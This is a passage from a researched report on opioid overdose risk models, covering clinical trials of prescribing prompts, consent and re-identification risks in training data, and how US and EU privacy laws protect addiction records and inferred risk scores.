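Clinicians can dismiss either kind of prompt. Any reasons they write go into the medical record, where colleagues can read them. In earlier studies, asking clinicians for a reason reduced opioid prescribing and unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions.

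The primary outcome is a score from 0 to 3 after four months, with one point each for having naloxone, staying below the 50-milligram dose, and not combining opioids with benzodiazepines. Gellad and colleagues enrolled 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025 and expect results by mid-2027.

The trial is too small to show whether the prompts prevent overdoses. If its flagged patients overdose as rarely as Hong and colleagues expect in Florida, about three of the 798 will overdose in four months. By a standard calculation, detecting a one-quarter reduction over three months would require about 73,000 flagged patients in each of two groups. Researchers measure prescribing instead, but safer prescribing may not lead to fewer overdoses. Naloxone does not prevent overdoses, but it can prevent a death if someone else is there to give it. A trial could therefore greatly increase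 access to naloxone without changing the number of overdoses.

### Separating the prediction from the care

A service that acts on risk scores does two things. It selects people and then gives them some kind of care. The benefit for an average person it selects is roughly

benefit = risk of the event × share of that risk which the care removes.

The benefit per patient treated depends on the patient's risk of overdose and on how much the care reduces that risk. A model can help clinics select patients at higher risk, but even a perfect model would not help if the care prevented no overdoses. In the Florida clinics, the risk of an overdose within three months is about one in 2,600 among all eligible patients and one in 333 among those flagged. If the care prevented a quarter of overdoses, the clinics would have to give it to about 10,400 unselected patients to prevent one overdose, but to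 only about 1,330 flagged patients. The model would therefore make the care almost eight times as efficient.

This calculation assumes that the care reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. As with decisions about prescribing, the people at the highest risk may not benefit most, for instance if their risk comes from homelessness or contaminated street drugs.

None of the trials described here isolates the model's contribution. In the STORM trial, both groups had scores on the dashboard and differed only in the duty to review patients. If that duty did reduce deaths, the same reviews might have helped patients chosen in some other way. In mPROVEN, comparing the flag with usual care will show whether risk information alone changes prescribing, and comparing the second and third groups will show what the prompts add. But the model selects the patients in all three groups, so the trial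 cannot show whether the model selects the right ones.

Other trials have tested hospital addiction consultations without a risk model. Ober, Murray-Krezan and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Addiction Consultation Service and Opioid Use Disorder Treatment*, randomly assigned 325 hospital patients with OUD to a specialist addiction team or usual care. Of the patients assigned to the team, 57.3% started medication for OUD in hospital, compared with 26.7% of those assigned to usual care. Another randomised trial, analysed in *Addiction Consult Services, Mortality, and Acute Care Utilization in Inpatients*, covered 1,355 admissions. Patients whose hospitals had a consultation service made fewer emergency visits over the following year, but their rates of hospital admission and death were not significantly different.

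These trials suggest that seeing a specialist team can greatly increase the number of patients who start medication, so a screener that sent many more people to such a team could do real good. But in Wisconsin, the share of patients who had a consultation barely rose, and the share who received medication did not rise. The trials also give little reason to expect that a consultation would nearly halve readmissions, although 30-day readmissions and admissions over a year are different measures.

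### Would a simple rule have selected the same patients?

A trial could test whether a model is worth using by giving the same care to patients chosen by the model and patients chosen by a simple rule. None of the studies here did this. The available comparisons test only which method finds more of the people who later have an event, and the models generally do better, as in the Medicare comparison. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reports that STORM identified nearly twice as many patients who later had an adverse event as earlier approaches did.

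The model and the usual rules seem to select quite different people, judging by the figures Gellad and colleagues used to plan mPROVEN. They assumed that after four months of usual care, 10% of flagged patients would be at or above the 50-milligram dose and 6% would be combining opioids with benzodiazepines. So at most 16% would meet either of these two common warning criteria at that point, though others might have met one earlier.

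The Florida clinics already had an alert based on simple rules, which suggested naloxone for patients on high doses, sedatives or methadone, among others. According to Hong and colleagues, clinicians found that it appeared too often, was inaccurate and was of little use. The clinics still run it alongside the new alert because the university's health system wants evidence that the new one works before removing the old one. The study will report how often clinicians order naloxone in response to each alert. This comparison is useful but biased, because the two alerts appear for different patients.

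In Wisconsin, a basic text search might have been enough to identify some patients. It would have found "heroin overdose" in the list of past conditions for the man with abdominal pain. The neural network probably finds some people whom a search would miss, since it outperformed a rule-based method at detecting opioid misuse in earlier tests. The hospital study did not measure how many of its 157 flagged stays a search would also have found.

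Rules based on prescriptions flag a patient for a specific risk that the prescriber can try to reduce, such as combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine, whereas a model with dozens of predictors may flag a patient who has no such obvious problem. Comparisons of accuracy don't measure this practical advantage. In mPROVEN, most flagged patients are likely to have the points for dose and drug combinations already, so naloxone offers by far the most room for improvement. The researchers assumed that the prompts would raise the share of patients with naloxone from 12% to 20.7%, but the share below the dose limit only from 90% to 92.7%. If the trial turns out that way, the model's main use will have been to choose who is offered naloxone, which a clinic could instead offer to everyone with an opioid prescription.

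## What have people agreed to when their answers train a model?

A model that selects people for care must first be trained on other people's data. Researchers who use insurance claims or prescription records rarely contact the patients, and mostly rely on the law for permission. Those who use self-report data usually justify it on the grounds that participants agreed. Most participants did agree to some use of their own answers, but consent forms seldom cover a health service applying the model to people who never took part.

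In research ethics, valid consent usually has four conditions. Participants must be told the purpose of the research, its risks and who will receive their data, and they must understand what they are told. They must be free to refuse without losing care or a doctor's goodwill, and they must be able to withdraw later.

### Consent to one study

These conditions are easiest to meet when the data serve a single study. Wei, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Privacy, Trust, and Equity*, surveyed 357 patients in Arizona about sharing their addiction records. Before the first question, the researchers explained in an online form what the study was for, that taking part was voluntary and that they would not collect names. Patients who read the form knew roughly what would happen to their answers.

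Fehrman's drug survey also began with ethics approval, informed consent and anonymous answers, but the data later spread beyond the original study. In September 2016, Fehrman and Egan (2016) released the answers through ICPSR, a social science data archive, as *Drug consumption, collected online March 2011 to March 2012, English-speaking countries*. A month later, the UCI Machine Learning Repository released them as *Drug Consumption (Quantified)* (2016), under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt them "for any purpose" if they give credit. Programmers have since copied the answers into statistics software. R Documentation's *Drug Consumption* describes a copy in a package for fair machine learning, with age, gender and race as "sensitive attributes".

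This is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one researchers collected them for. It lets other scientists check the original results or try better methods. But Fehrman and colleagues do not mention, when describing recruitment, whether the consent form told participants about a public release. If it did not, programmers have been using as test data the answers of people who agreed to help with a psychology study. Whether that harms the participants depends largely on whether anyone can identify them.

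### Identifying someone from a few answers

The public file contains no names. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Donation Policy* requires donors to remove information that identifies people, but a few ordinary facts combined can still identify someone.

Suppose a man knows that a colleague took part in the survey. He also knows that she lives in Ireland, is between 35 and 44, and has a doctorate. The repository publishes the number of respondents who gave each answer, so he can estimate how many others fit the same description. The estimates below assume that the characteristics are unrelated.

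| What he knows | Share of respondents | Other respondents who also fit |
|---|---|---|
| She took part | | 1,884 |
| She lives in Ireland | 20 of 1,885 people | 19 |
| She is a woman | 50.0% | 9.5 |
| She is 35 to 44 | 18.9% | 1.8 |
| She has a doctorate | 4.7% | 0.08 |

So there is about a 92% chance that only her record fits. From it he would learn when she last used heroin, cocaine and 16 other substances, and how neurotic and impulsive her answers made her seem. The file stores the answers as decimals, but the repository publishes the key, in which, for example, 0.21128 means Ireland.

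Someone trying to identify a woman's record needs to know that she took part, because otherwise the record could belong to any of the many women in Ireland who fit the description. But this survey recruited people through their acquaintances, so some participants' friends would know. Fehrman reduced the risk by asking for age bands instead of exact ages. ICPSR also reviews data before release and alters them where necessary to protect confidentiality.

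### Broad consent

All of Us, the US research programme whose surveys and health records Jiang and colleagues used, asks for broad consent, which means agreement to studies that have not yet been planned. In its consent form, the programme told adults that the research could be "on nearly any topic", that the researchers could be anywhere in the world and could work for drug companies, and that it could keep the data indefinitely (All of Us Research Program, 2020). Participants could skip any survey question. Sharing their health records required a separate authorisation, and the programme warned in the consent form that these records might reveal alcohol or drug use.

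According to the All of Us Research Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participants cannot choose which studies use their information. The programme's scale makes that choice hard to offer. NIH (2026), the US medical research agency that runs the programme, reports that survey responses from 747,000 people are available and that nearly 23,000 researchers have contributed to publications using the programme's data. Asking everyone again before each study would be slow, and anyone who did not reply would drop out of the data.

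The All of Us Research Program relies on controls instead of repeated consent. Its *Data and Privacy* lists several, including removing names, making researchers promise not to identify anyone, and banning the sale of the data or their use for targeted advertising. These controls protect participants' privacy but give them no say over what their data are used for. Someone may want to help cancer research but strongly object to a model that flags patients for opioid misuse, and broad consent does not let them accept one and refuse the other.

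It is also doubtful that people understand such an open-ended agreement well. People must agree that they understand the All of Us Research Program before they join, but this is weak evidence that they do. According to *‘It’s a No-Man’s Land’ (2021)*, an article on genetic data sharing that discusses All of Us, it is unclear how well participants understand the risks of sharing their DNA. Participants may find it even harder to foresee predictions about drug use, because they have little reason to connect questions about housing or concentration with opioids.

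### Public posts

Yang and colleagues trained models to recognise stages of opioid use in Reddit posts without relying on consent. An ethics board approved the study, and they describe the posts as "publicly available and anonymous". They removed identifying details with software, checked the posts by hand, and kept usernames out of the dataset.

The case for this approach is that anyone could already read the posts, and that asking permission would mean contacting thousands of strangers about their drug use. But people on a recovery forum write mainly for others with similar experiences. In this study, crowd workers paid $15 an hour also read and sorted the posts. Yang and colleagues quote from several posts, including one by a teenager who describes becoming addicted. Someone who searches for the exact words may be able to find the account that posted them, and perhaps everything else that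 person has written.

Yang and colleagues hope that their models could help health professionals and social workers identify people at risk of overdose. This purpose is in tension with the argument that consent is unnecessary because the posts are anonymous, since a social worker could not use truly anonymous posts to reach the people who wrote them. Using the data only to study how addiction develops would avoid this problem.

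### Predictions about people who never took part

Suppose 1,000 volunteers have similar medical records, showing early refills, emergency visits and an anxiety diagnosis, and 300 of them report heroin use in a survey. A model trained on their data would give any patient with similar records about a 30% chance of using heroin. One such patient may never have heard of the survey and may have decided not to tell her doctor that she uses heroin. The model can estimate her risk from her records alone, so staying out of research does not protect her from being assessed.

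It can be argued that this wrongs her even when the inference is correct. She should decide whether and when to tell anyone about her drug use, partly because she could lose a job or custody of a child as a result. The inference takes that decision away from her. A secret lie detector would do the same, and its accuracy would not excuse using it. A correct inference can even be worse for her than a wrong one, because she cannot truthfully deny it. The volunteers could not have given permission on her behalf, since they could agree only to the use of their own answers.

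The main reply is that clinicians have always inferred things that patients don't tell them. A doctor who notices needle marks is using knowledge that doctors gained from earlier patients, and nobody thinks those patients needed permission from everyone who came after them. If learning general facts from volunteers wronged everyone else, studying smokers to find out whether smoking causes lung cancer would have been wrong.

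This reply is convincing about training a model but much less so about using one. Volunteers who help show that certain records often go with heroin use have not wronged anyone. A patient who visits a doctor knows that the doctor is assessing her, and she can answer a question or correct a mistake. But a health system can use a model to score hundreds of thousands of people without telling them, including someone who came in with a sprained ankle, and store the results where other staff can see them. The volunteers' consent does nothing to justify that, so a health service that wants consent for scoring has to ask its own patients.

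One risk listed in the 2020 All of Us form is that others could use the data "to support harmful ideas about groups", such as people of the same race or sex. This is the closest the list comes to the risk of a prediction about one particular patient, but the two risks are different.

### Withdrawing after training

Participants in the All of Us Research Program can withdraw at any time. The programme then destroys their samples and stops supplying their data for new studies. But it cannot recall data that researchers already have, and it will supply old data again if someone needs them to check an earlier result. It also keeps the person's name and contact details to comply with research law. According to an older programme fact sheet, people who leave can choose to let researchers keep using what they have already contributed.

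Withdrawing from a database does not change a model that researchers have already trained. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on data from about 182,000 people, so even retraining it without one of them would usually make almost no difference to its predictions. Withdrawal is therefore of little use to someone who objects to the model's purpose. A large group could have more influence by leaving together, but if many people with opioid use disorder (OUD) withdrew, new models would probably be less accurate for people like them.

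Withdrawal can still matter for privacy, depending on the method. Fehrman and colleagues and Islam and colleagues both tried k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new person by finding the most similar people in the training data. In its standard form, that model must store participants' answers, so anyone who receives a copy also gets the answers. A logistic regression can instead be shared as a short list of weights, without the answers.

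Participants in anonymous surveys may have no way to withdraw their answers. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, nobody can link the record numbers in Fehrman's data to participants. Even if a participant recognised her own answers, she could not get back the copies that others have downloaded. A good consent form would explain, before the first question, that anonymity protects participants from exposure but also prevents them from withdrawing their answers.

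### Teenagers and people under pressure

Addiction prevention researchers have good reason to study teenagers, since early drug use predicts later problems. US research rules generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Asking permission for a drug survey may lead a parent to question the child, and a teenager who expects a parent to see the answers has a strong reason to lie. Teenagers whose parents are neglectful or use drugs themselves may be the least likely to get permission. Ethics boards can sometimes waive parental permission, but the researchers then need another way to protect the child.

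Even with parental permission, people other than the student may also supply information. Fehrman and colleagues describe a study by Bulut and Bucak in which 671 students answered 20 questions on topics such as family relations, money and temperament. Their teachers then answered five more, including whether the student had been disciplined, had alcohol problems or misused drugs. The data could therefore include a teacher's opinion about a student's drug use even if the student chose not to mention it. The best model sorted students into five risk classes with a reported accuracy of 98%.

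Researchers often cannot tell who is a minor online. Fehrman's participants only had to declare that they were 18 or older, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine the demographics of the Reddit users, so some of the posts may come from children.

Adults in treatment may find it hard to refuse for different reasons. A patient who depends on a centre for medicine or a bed may think refusing an interview would count against them, even if nobody says so. Islam and colleagues interviewed patients in rehabilitation centres but do not mention consent or ethics approval in their paper. People in custody may hope that cooperating will help them get released, which is one reason US rules add protections for research on prisoners.

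Someone in acute drug withdrawal may be too ill to understand an explanation and may agree to anything that seems likely to bring relief sooner. Researchers can wait until the symptoms have eased to ask for consent, or ask again at that point and discard the data if the person refuses. It is also easier to refuse when the person asking is not part of the treatment team.

Payment can add pressure. Wei and colleagues gave each participant a $20 gift card, and 39% of their sample had a yearly income of $10,000 or less. The card is modest payment for someone's time, and refusing it is not a serious loss. The All of Us Research Program offers its $25 payment only to people who also share their health records, which rewards them for disclosing more.

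### Certificates of Confidentiality

People who answer drug surveys may be admitting to crimes. In the US, a Certificate of Confidentiality protects researchers from having to hand over such answers to a court or the police. NIH now issues certificates automatically when it funds research that collects identifiable, sensitive information, and researchers without federal funding can apply for one. Courts cannot use the protected data as evidence without the participant's consent. The protection covers data with even a very small risk of identifying someone, so removing names does not end it.

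Confidentiality has important exceptions. The All of Us Research Program tells participants that it will disclose identifying information if it learns that they are abusing or neglecting a dependant, plan to harm themselves or someone else, or have a disease that threatens public health, such as measles. It will also disclose whatever US laws and regulations require, for example during an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration. It says, cautiously, that its certificates will "help us fight" legal demands.

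A certificate also does not prevent hacking. It protects only information that researchers gathered. If a patient tells both a researcher and her doctor that she uses heroin, the certificate does not cover the doctor's own note. Nor does it cover a risk score that a clinic calculates in ordinary care, even if the model learned from protected answers. Volunteers whose data trained the model may therefore have stronger protection against a subpoena than the patients it scores.

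### What patients would agree to share

There is little direct evidence on what people with substance use problems want, but Wei and colleagues provide some. They recruited adults from four community organisations in Arizona through texts, emails and patient portals. The 13-question survey covered stigma, trust, experience of discrimination, how sensitive patients considered their addiction data, and how willing they were to share them. The table gives average willingness on a scale from 1 (never share) to 5 (always share).

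| Recipient or purpose | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Providers at the patient's own facility | 4.15 |
| Emergency providers | 3.83 |
| Providers elsewhere | 3.18 |
| *Purposes outside the facility:* | |
| Access in an emergency | 4.0 |
| Improving the patient's care | 3.6 |
| Starting or changing medication | 3.5 |
| Research | 3.3 |
| Health insurance refunds | 3.2 |
| Discussing employment with a social worker | 3.1 |

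Patients were clearly more willing to share data for their own care than for research, though the average for research was still slightly above the middle of the scale. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.4 for research, so a single policy would fit many patients badly. Nearly half (47.6%) reported discrimination by providers outside their facility, compared with 8.7% at the facility. Patients who trusted their providers were considerably more willing to share data at the facility (a correlation of 0.48), but only slightly more willing to share it elsewhere (0.16).

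The findings on stigma are less clear than the study's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, patients who experienced more stigma were less willing to share, especially with outside providers, and Frimpong and Hlormenu repeat this. But the published correlations between the three measures of stigma and willingness to share with outside providers are all close to zero (0.07 to 0.09). Patients who expected judgement from their providers were somewhat less willing to share at their own facility (−0.18) and in emergencies (−0.17). Those who felt more ashamed of their substance use were slightly more willing to share at their own facility (0.22).

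Wei and colleagues did not include training a predictive model, or using one to score other patients, among the purposes. The figure for research is the closest guide, but it may be too high. The people who answered were probably more engaged with their care than most, and people who are very reluctant to share information about their drug use are less likely to fill in a survey about it.

### Reuse and candour

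People are more likely to hide drug use when an honest answer can count against them, so a clinic that reuses answers may know less about its patients as a result. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients use heroin and 80 of them say so on a confidential form. The clinic then starts using the form to decide who gets opioids, and only 40 report their heroin use. Recorded use falls from 8% to 4%, although nobody has stopped. The clinic may conclude that it needs to provide less addiction treatment, and its doctors lose information they need to prescribe safely.

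The model would also become less accurate for some groups than for others. Parents who fear losing custody and people on probation have the most to lose from an honest answer, so they would probably be among the first to stop giving one. A model trained on the new answers would underestimate heroin use among people like them and give low risk scores to some of those who most need help.

Wei and colleagues measured what patients said they would share and did not test whether patients answer differently when they know their answers will be reused. Their results still suggest that health services could lose some of patients' willingness to share, since it was highest at the facility where patients receive care. *Advancing Health Equity Through Substance Use Medical Record Data Sharing* describes related focus groups in which providers said that patients are less reluctant to disclose drug use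 when they understand the reason for sharing. A clinic can explain that a doctor needs to know about heroin use to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs. Reassuring patients is much harder if the same answer may also lead the clinic to refuse a prescription.

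## Who can see the records and the score, and what does the law protect?

Patients rarely have a choice about the records behind most risk scores, because pharmacies, hospitals and insurers create them in the course of care, and state laws require some of these organisations to hand over copies. In the US, the legal protection for information about a person's addiction depends heavily on who recorded it.

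### Prescription databases and the police

When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, such as an opioid or a benzodiazepine, it sends the state's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) a record that names the patient, the prescriber and the drug. Patients generally cannot opt out. Doctors and pharmacists search the database for overlapping prescriptions, and NarxCare calculates its scores from the same data. By early 2018, 39 states required at least some prescribers or pharmacists to check the database, according to *Big Data and the Opioid Crisis* (2018), a law journal article that argues for pooling more of these data. *Deploying Prescription Drug Monitoring to Address the Overdose Crisis* (Beletsky, 2018) traces the programs' design to law enforcement, which wanted to track and restrict the supply of addictive drugs. The number of states with a program grew from 13 in 1999 to all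 50 in 2016.

Police can search the databases too, on terms that vary by state. *Big Data and the Opioid Crisis* cites a 2016 count by the Pew Charitable Trusts, in which 20 programs let police search as part of an active investigation and 30 required a court order, subpoena, search warrant or grand jury order. The requirements in the second group vary in strictness. To get a search warrant, police must convince a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, whereas an agency can often issue a subpoena itself if the records are relevant to its investigation.

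In 2013, a Utah detective investigating the theft of opioids from ambulances searched the prescription records of all 480 employees of a fire department without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two employees with prescription fraud but later dropped the charges. The searches had nothing to do with either employee's conduct. Utah then changed its law to require a warrant. Massachusetts already prohibited the use of its prescription database for "general screening" and allowed searches only in support of an open investigation.

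A strict state law may not stop federal agents from obtaining prescription records. Oregon required a court order, but the federal Drug Enforcement Administration demanded records with its own subpoenas, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode the state's requirement. In a 2022 case from New Hampshire, another appeals court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in prescription records held by a PDMP, so the US Constitution did not require a warrant.

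### The Massachusetts data warehouse

PDMPs hold only prescription records, but in 2015 the Massachusetts legislature empowered the state's health department to link individuals' records from several agencies to monitor opioid overdoses. The resulting Public Health Data Warehouse combines more than twenty sources and covers residents aged 11 and older with public or private health insurance, over 98% of the state's population. Including their records did not require their consent. The department removes identifying details from the records, which researchers then use inside a secure computer system.

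In 2019, a University of Massachusetts team asked 39 people about the ethics of such data. The participants were researchers, patient advocates, and "gatekeepers" such as data managers and lawyers. The team recruited the advocates through support networks for families affected by overdose, so people with opioid use disorder (OUD) themselves may have had little direct say.

Most participants understood that the data were anonymous, but some still feared that the government or others could use them to deny insurance claims or welfare, take away jobs or children, or prosecute people. Others worried that linked data would last indefinitely and permanently mark someone as having opioid use disorder. Participants did not report that the warehouse had caused any of these harms, but researchers who also worked as clinicians pointed out that the fear alone could keep some patients away from care.

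Participants disagreed about how much control people should have over their records. Some wanted clearer consent forms. Others argued that if people had to opt in, those with the least trust in medicine would stay out, and policies based on the remaining data would serve them badly. One gatekeeper compared the warehouse to other disease surveillance, which people cannot opt out of. Letting people edit their records also had little support, because it would make the data less accurate.

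Participants gave much wider support to advisory boards that include people with OUD and their families and have a say in both the research questions and how researchers publish the results. When asked which uses should be off limits, participants most often named criminal justice, though a few thought the emergency justified any research with proper safeguards. The team recommended setting such limits, sharing control of the data with the people affected, and telling the public how the state uses and protects it.

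One gatekeeper said that the state tells people it will never use the warehouse for clinical decisions, because nobody can trace a record back to a patient. Like the anonymous Reddit posts, the data could help find individuals at high risk only if someone restored their identities.

### The general health privacy rule

The main US health privacy rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies to health care providers that bill electronically, health insurers, and the companies that handle data for them. It protects information about identifiable patients, but these organisations can generally share it for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without separate consent. Operations include quality improvement and planning care for groups of patients, so a health system can usually calculate an overdose score for every patient without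 asking them. Using or sharing the information for research is subject to separate conditions, and HIPAA does not restrict data from which an organisation has properly removed identifying details.

HIPAA also permits disclosures that other laws require, so pharmacies can report to a PDMP. If the state agency holding the data is not a health provider or insurer, state law mostly determines who can see them. Courts can order disclosure, and lawyers can sometimes get records with a subpoena if they have tried to notify the patient or obtain a protective order.

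Patients have a right to see their own records, including those an organisation uses to make decisions about them. This should normally cover a risk score that clinicians act on, but a patient who does not know the score exists is unlikely to ask for it. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that a rule published in November 2026 shortens the deadline for providing records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and organisations have another 180 days to comply. The US Government Accountability Office's review of the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, cites the health department's view that the changes will also promote the sharing of patient information to coordinate care, which may mean that more people see the records.

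How well these rights protect patients depends on enforcement. The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights has announced far fewer settlements since early 2025 (Fisher, 2026, *Record Access Remains an Issue*). In August 2026, it announced its first settlement of the year about patients' access to their own records.

### Stricter protection for addiction treatment records

A separate regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, covers records from addiction treatment. Congress wanted people to be able to seek help without fear of prosecution or discrimination. Part 2 applies to federally assisted programs that provide diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use disorders, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Issues Updated Model Notices of Privacy Practices*. Federal assistance is defined broadly and includes Medicare payments and tax exemption. The regulation also binds the programs' contractors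 and others who lawfully hold the records, according to Reed Smith's *Two breach reports to OCR for same data breach*.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised Part 2 to bring it closer to HIPAA. The table draws on HHS's *Fact Sheet 42 CFR Part 2 Final Rule*, the Network for Public Health Law's *Summary of 42 CFR Part 2* (2024), and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *HHS Aligns Part 2 Program Confidentiality Rules with HIPAA Standards* (2025).

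| | HIPAA | Part 2 before the revision | Part 2 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing for treatment, payment and operations | No separate consent | Consent for each use or disclosure | One consent for all future sharing |
| Passing the records on | Allowed for the same purposes | Usually needed new consent | Providers and insurers under HIPAA can pass them on by its rules |
| Use against the patient in legal proceedings | Possible with a court order and sometimes a subpoena | Needed consent or a court order in criminal cases | Needs consent or a court order in civil, criminal, administrative and legislative proceedings |
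| De-identified data for public health authorities | Allowed | Not allowed without consent | Allowed |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Criminal | Civil and criminal |

The revision makes it easier to share records within health care and harder to use them against patients. A clinic cannot combine consent for legal proceedings with any other consent, so a patient cannot agree to the use of their records in a prosecution by signing a general treatment form. Sharing the session notes that counsellors keep separately also requires its own consent.

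A patient who signs the single consent so that her family doctor can see her methadone dose may also be allowing a hospital group to use her treatment record for its operations, which could include running a risk model. She can ask for limits on some disclosures. She also has a new right to a list of who received her records, but in January 2026 HHS had not yet set a date for this right because it was waiting to revise the matching HIPAA right first.

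Organisations had to comply by 16 February 2026. On that day, the Office for Civil Rights began accepting complaints and data breach reports under Part 2, and it can now impose fines or require an organisation to correct its practices. HHS described this as the first civil enforcement available for these records. Three days later, the office announced a settlement with Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment centre, but that case was about HIPAA's security rule.

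### Does Part 2 cover a score that infers addiction?

Suppose a family doctor's software uses a woman's ordinary prescriptions for back pain to calculate a 40% chance that she has opioid use disorder (OUD). She has never sought addiction treatment. Police or her former husband's lawyer could find the score useful, so it matters whether Part 2 protects it.

The law behind Part 2 protects records of a patient's "identity, diagnosis, prognosis, or treatment" that a federally assisted program or activity keeps in connection with addiction prevention, treatment or research, among other purposes. This arguably covers her score, because the score resembles a prognosis, the doctor may be using it for prevention, and the practice probably receives Medicare payments.

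The regulation that applies this law is narrower and protects only information from addiction "programs". An ordinary medical practice is not a program just because a doctor there sometimes treats addiction. Within a practice or hospital, the regulation covers only units that present themselves as providing addiction care, and staff who are identified as addiction specialists and mainly do that work. It also defines a patient as someone who has applied for or received diagnosis, treatment or referral from a program. The woman has done neither, so Part 2 almost certainly does not cover her score.

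Other sources of the score lead to different answers, some of them less certain.

| Who calculates the score, and from what | Likely protection |
|---|---|
| Family doctor, from ordinary prescriptions | HIPAA |
| Insurer, from claims that include none from addiction programs | HIPAA |
| State PDMP, from dispensed drugs | Mainly state law |
| Hospital, partly from a methadone clinic's records | HIPAA, and probably Part2's limits on legal proceedings |
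| Addiction clinic, about its own patient | HIPAA and Part 2 |

HIPAA and Part 2 can both apply to records from a single hospital stay. In Wisconsin, HIPAA alone would probably protect the screener's alert in a general ward's records, while Part 2 would probably also protect a note by the addiction team that responded to the alert.

A woman who goes to an addiction clinic therefore has stronger protection in court than one whom a model has only flagged as possibly addicted. This is hard to justify, because the flagged woman may not have the disorder, and fear of exposure could keep people away from a family doctor just as it does from an addiction clinic. Congress could extend the limits on using records in legal proceedings to any record of an inferred addiction, without requiring more consent for sharing between doctors.

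### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines special categories of data by their content. Information about a person's health is one of these categories, and organisations cannot use it unless a listed exception applies. The EU's highest court has interpreted these categories broadly. It held in 2022 that they can include data that reveal something sensitive only by inference, and in 2024 that orders for pharmacy-only medicines on an online marketplace were health data, even when no prescription was needed. An opioid risk score calculated from prescriptions would very likely count too, whether a hospital, an insurer or an app company held it.

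The exceptions include health care, public health and some research, so a European health service may be able to score its patients under national law without their consent. It must still tell people how it uses their data and limit that use to a stated purpose, and it must usually assess the risks before it starts scoring on a large scale.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The restriction does not cover a doctor who considers a score along with other evidence before deciding. But a 2023 judgment about Schufa, a German credit agency, held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a risk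 score if pharmacists or doctors nearly always refused opioids to people above the threshold, but how far it extends to medicine is uncertain.

A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space, will open health records to more research and innovation, mostly from 2029. It prohibits people who get data this way from using it for advertising or for decisions that harm individuals, including decisions about jobs and insurance. US law has no single equivalent list of prohibited uses.

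### Uses by insurers, employers and public agencies

Some of the uses the Massachusetts participants feared have happened elsewhere, though the documented cases below mostly involve ordinary records or a person's own disclosure.

Health insurers use prescription claims to select patients for the lock-in programmes described earlier. Life insurers check applicants' prescription histories, usually with permission that applicants sign to get a quote. In 2018, the Boston radio station WBUR reported that a life insurer had rejected a nurse because her records included naloxone. She worked in an addiction programme and carried the drug to save other people. The insurer made the same inference that a crude risk model might, and penalised her for a precaution that health services want people to take.

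Employers have also acted on information about treatment. A South Carolina childcare company fired a teacher after he disclosed that he took Suboxone, a brand of buprenorphine, and it settled a federal discrimination case in 2018. Stricter rules on medical records would not have helped him, because the company learned of the treatment from him. US disability law protects many people in treatment or recovery, but it generally does not protect someone from being fired for current illegal drug use.

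Since 2016, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a model to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. It calculates a score from linked county records, which have included the use of public mental health and addiction services. These records contain less about parents with private insurance, so the same treatment could affect a poor parent's score but not a richer parent's. The model estimates the chance of later involvement with child welfare, not of drug use, and does not use hospitals' opioid scores.

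A public agency can also use addiction data to a person's advantage. States must introduce work requirements for some adults with Medicaid by 1 January 2027, under CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). Each month, many will need to complete 80 hours of work or other approved activities, or earn at least $580, according to Legal Action Center's *Important Medicaid Updates for Organizations Working with People with Substance Use Disorders*. People can be exempt if a substance use disorder significantly impairs their ability to comply, or if they are in certain treatment programmes, but a diagnosis alone may not be enough. States can accept a person's own word in 2027, but from 2028 they will generally require documents if these are reasonably available. Some people will therefore need to tell a benefits agency about their addiction to keep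 their health insurance.

Part 2 also covers records used to decide these exemptions from work requirements. Stollings (2026), in *Strengthening Critical Protection for Sensitive Substance Use Disorder Information*, reports new federal guidance that patients must consent to this use, but that an earlier general consent for treatment, payment and operations is enough. This spares sick people more paperwork, though few who signed the form at a clinic probably expected it to cover a work requirement. States might also want to use a risk model to find people who qualify for an exemption. That could help those who never apply, as long as states don't treat a low score as evidence that someone is well enough to work.

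None of these cases shows an employer, court or child welfare agency acting on an opioid risk score from a clinic. The Utah searches and the rejected nurse make such uses plausible but do not show how common they would be. They also suggest that misuse would be hard to detect, because a person who loses a job or an insurance policy may never learn which record counted against them.

### Addiction and mental health apps

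Many wellness apps fall outside HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, though people who seek help through an app or website may assume that it always applies. Some companies have promised to follow HIPAA and failed to do so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has brought several cases against such companies for deceiving their customers.

In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Monument, an online alcohol treatment service that had promised its users complete confidentiality. According to the FTC, Monument shared information about as many as 84,000 people with advertising platforms, including Meta and Google, between 2020 and 2022. Tracking code on its website reported users' actions under labels such as "Paid: Weekly Therapy", along with details that could identify them, such as email addresses. Even without a diagnosis, a record of paying for therapy at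 an alcohol treatment company suggests that someone is being treated for a drinking problem.

The settlement banned Monument from sharing health information for advertising, which it had stopped doing two years earlier, and required it to ask the recipients to delete what they had received. The settlement also imposed a $2.5 million penalty but suspended it because the company could not pay, so users received no compensation from it.

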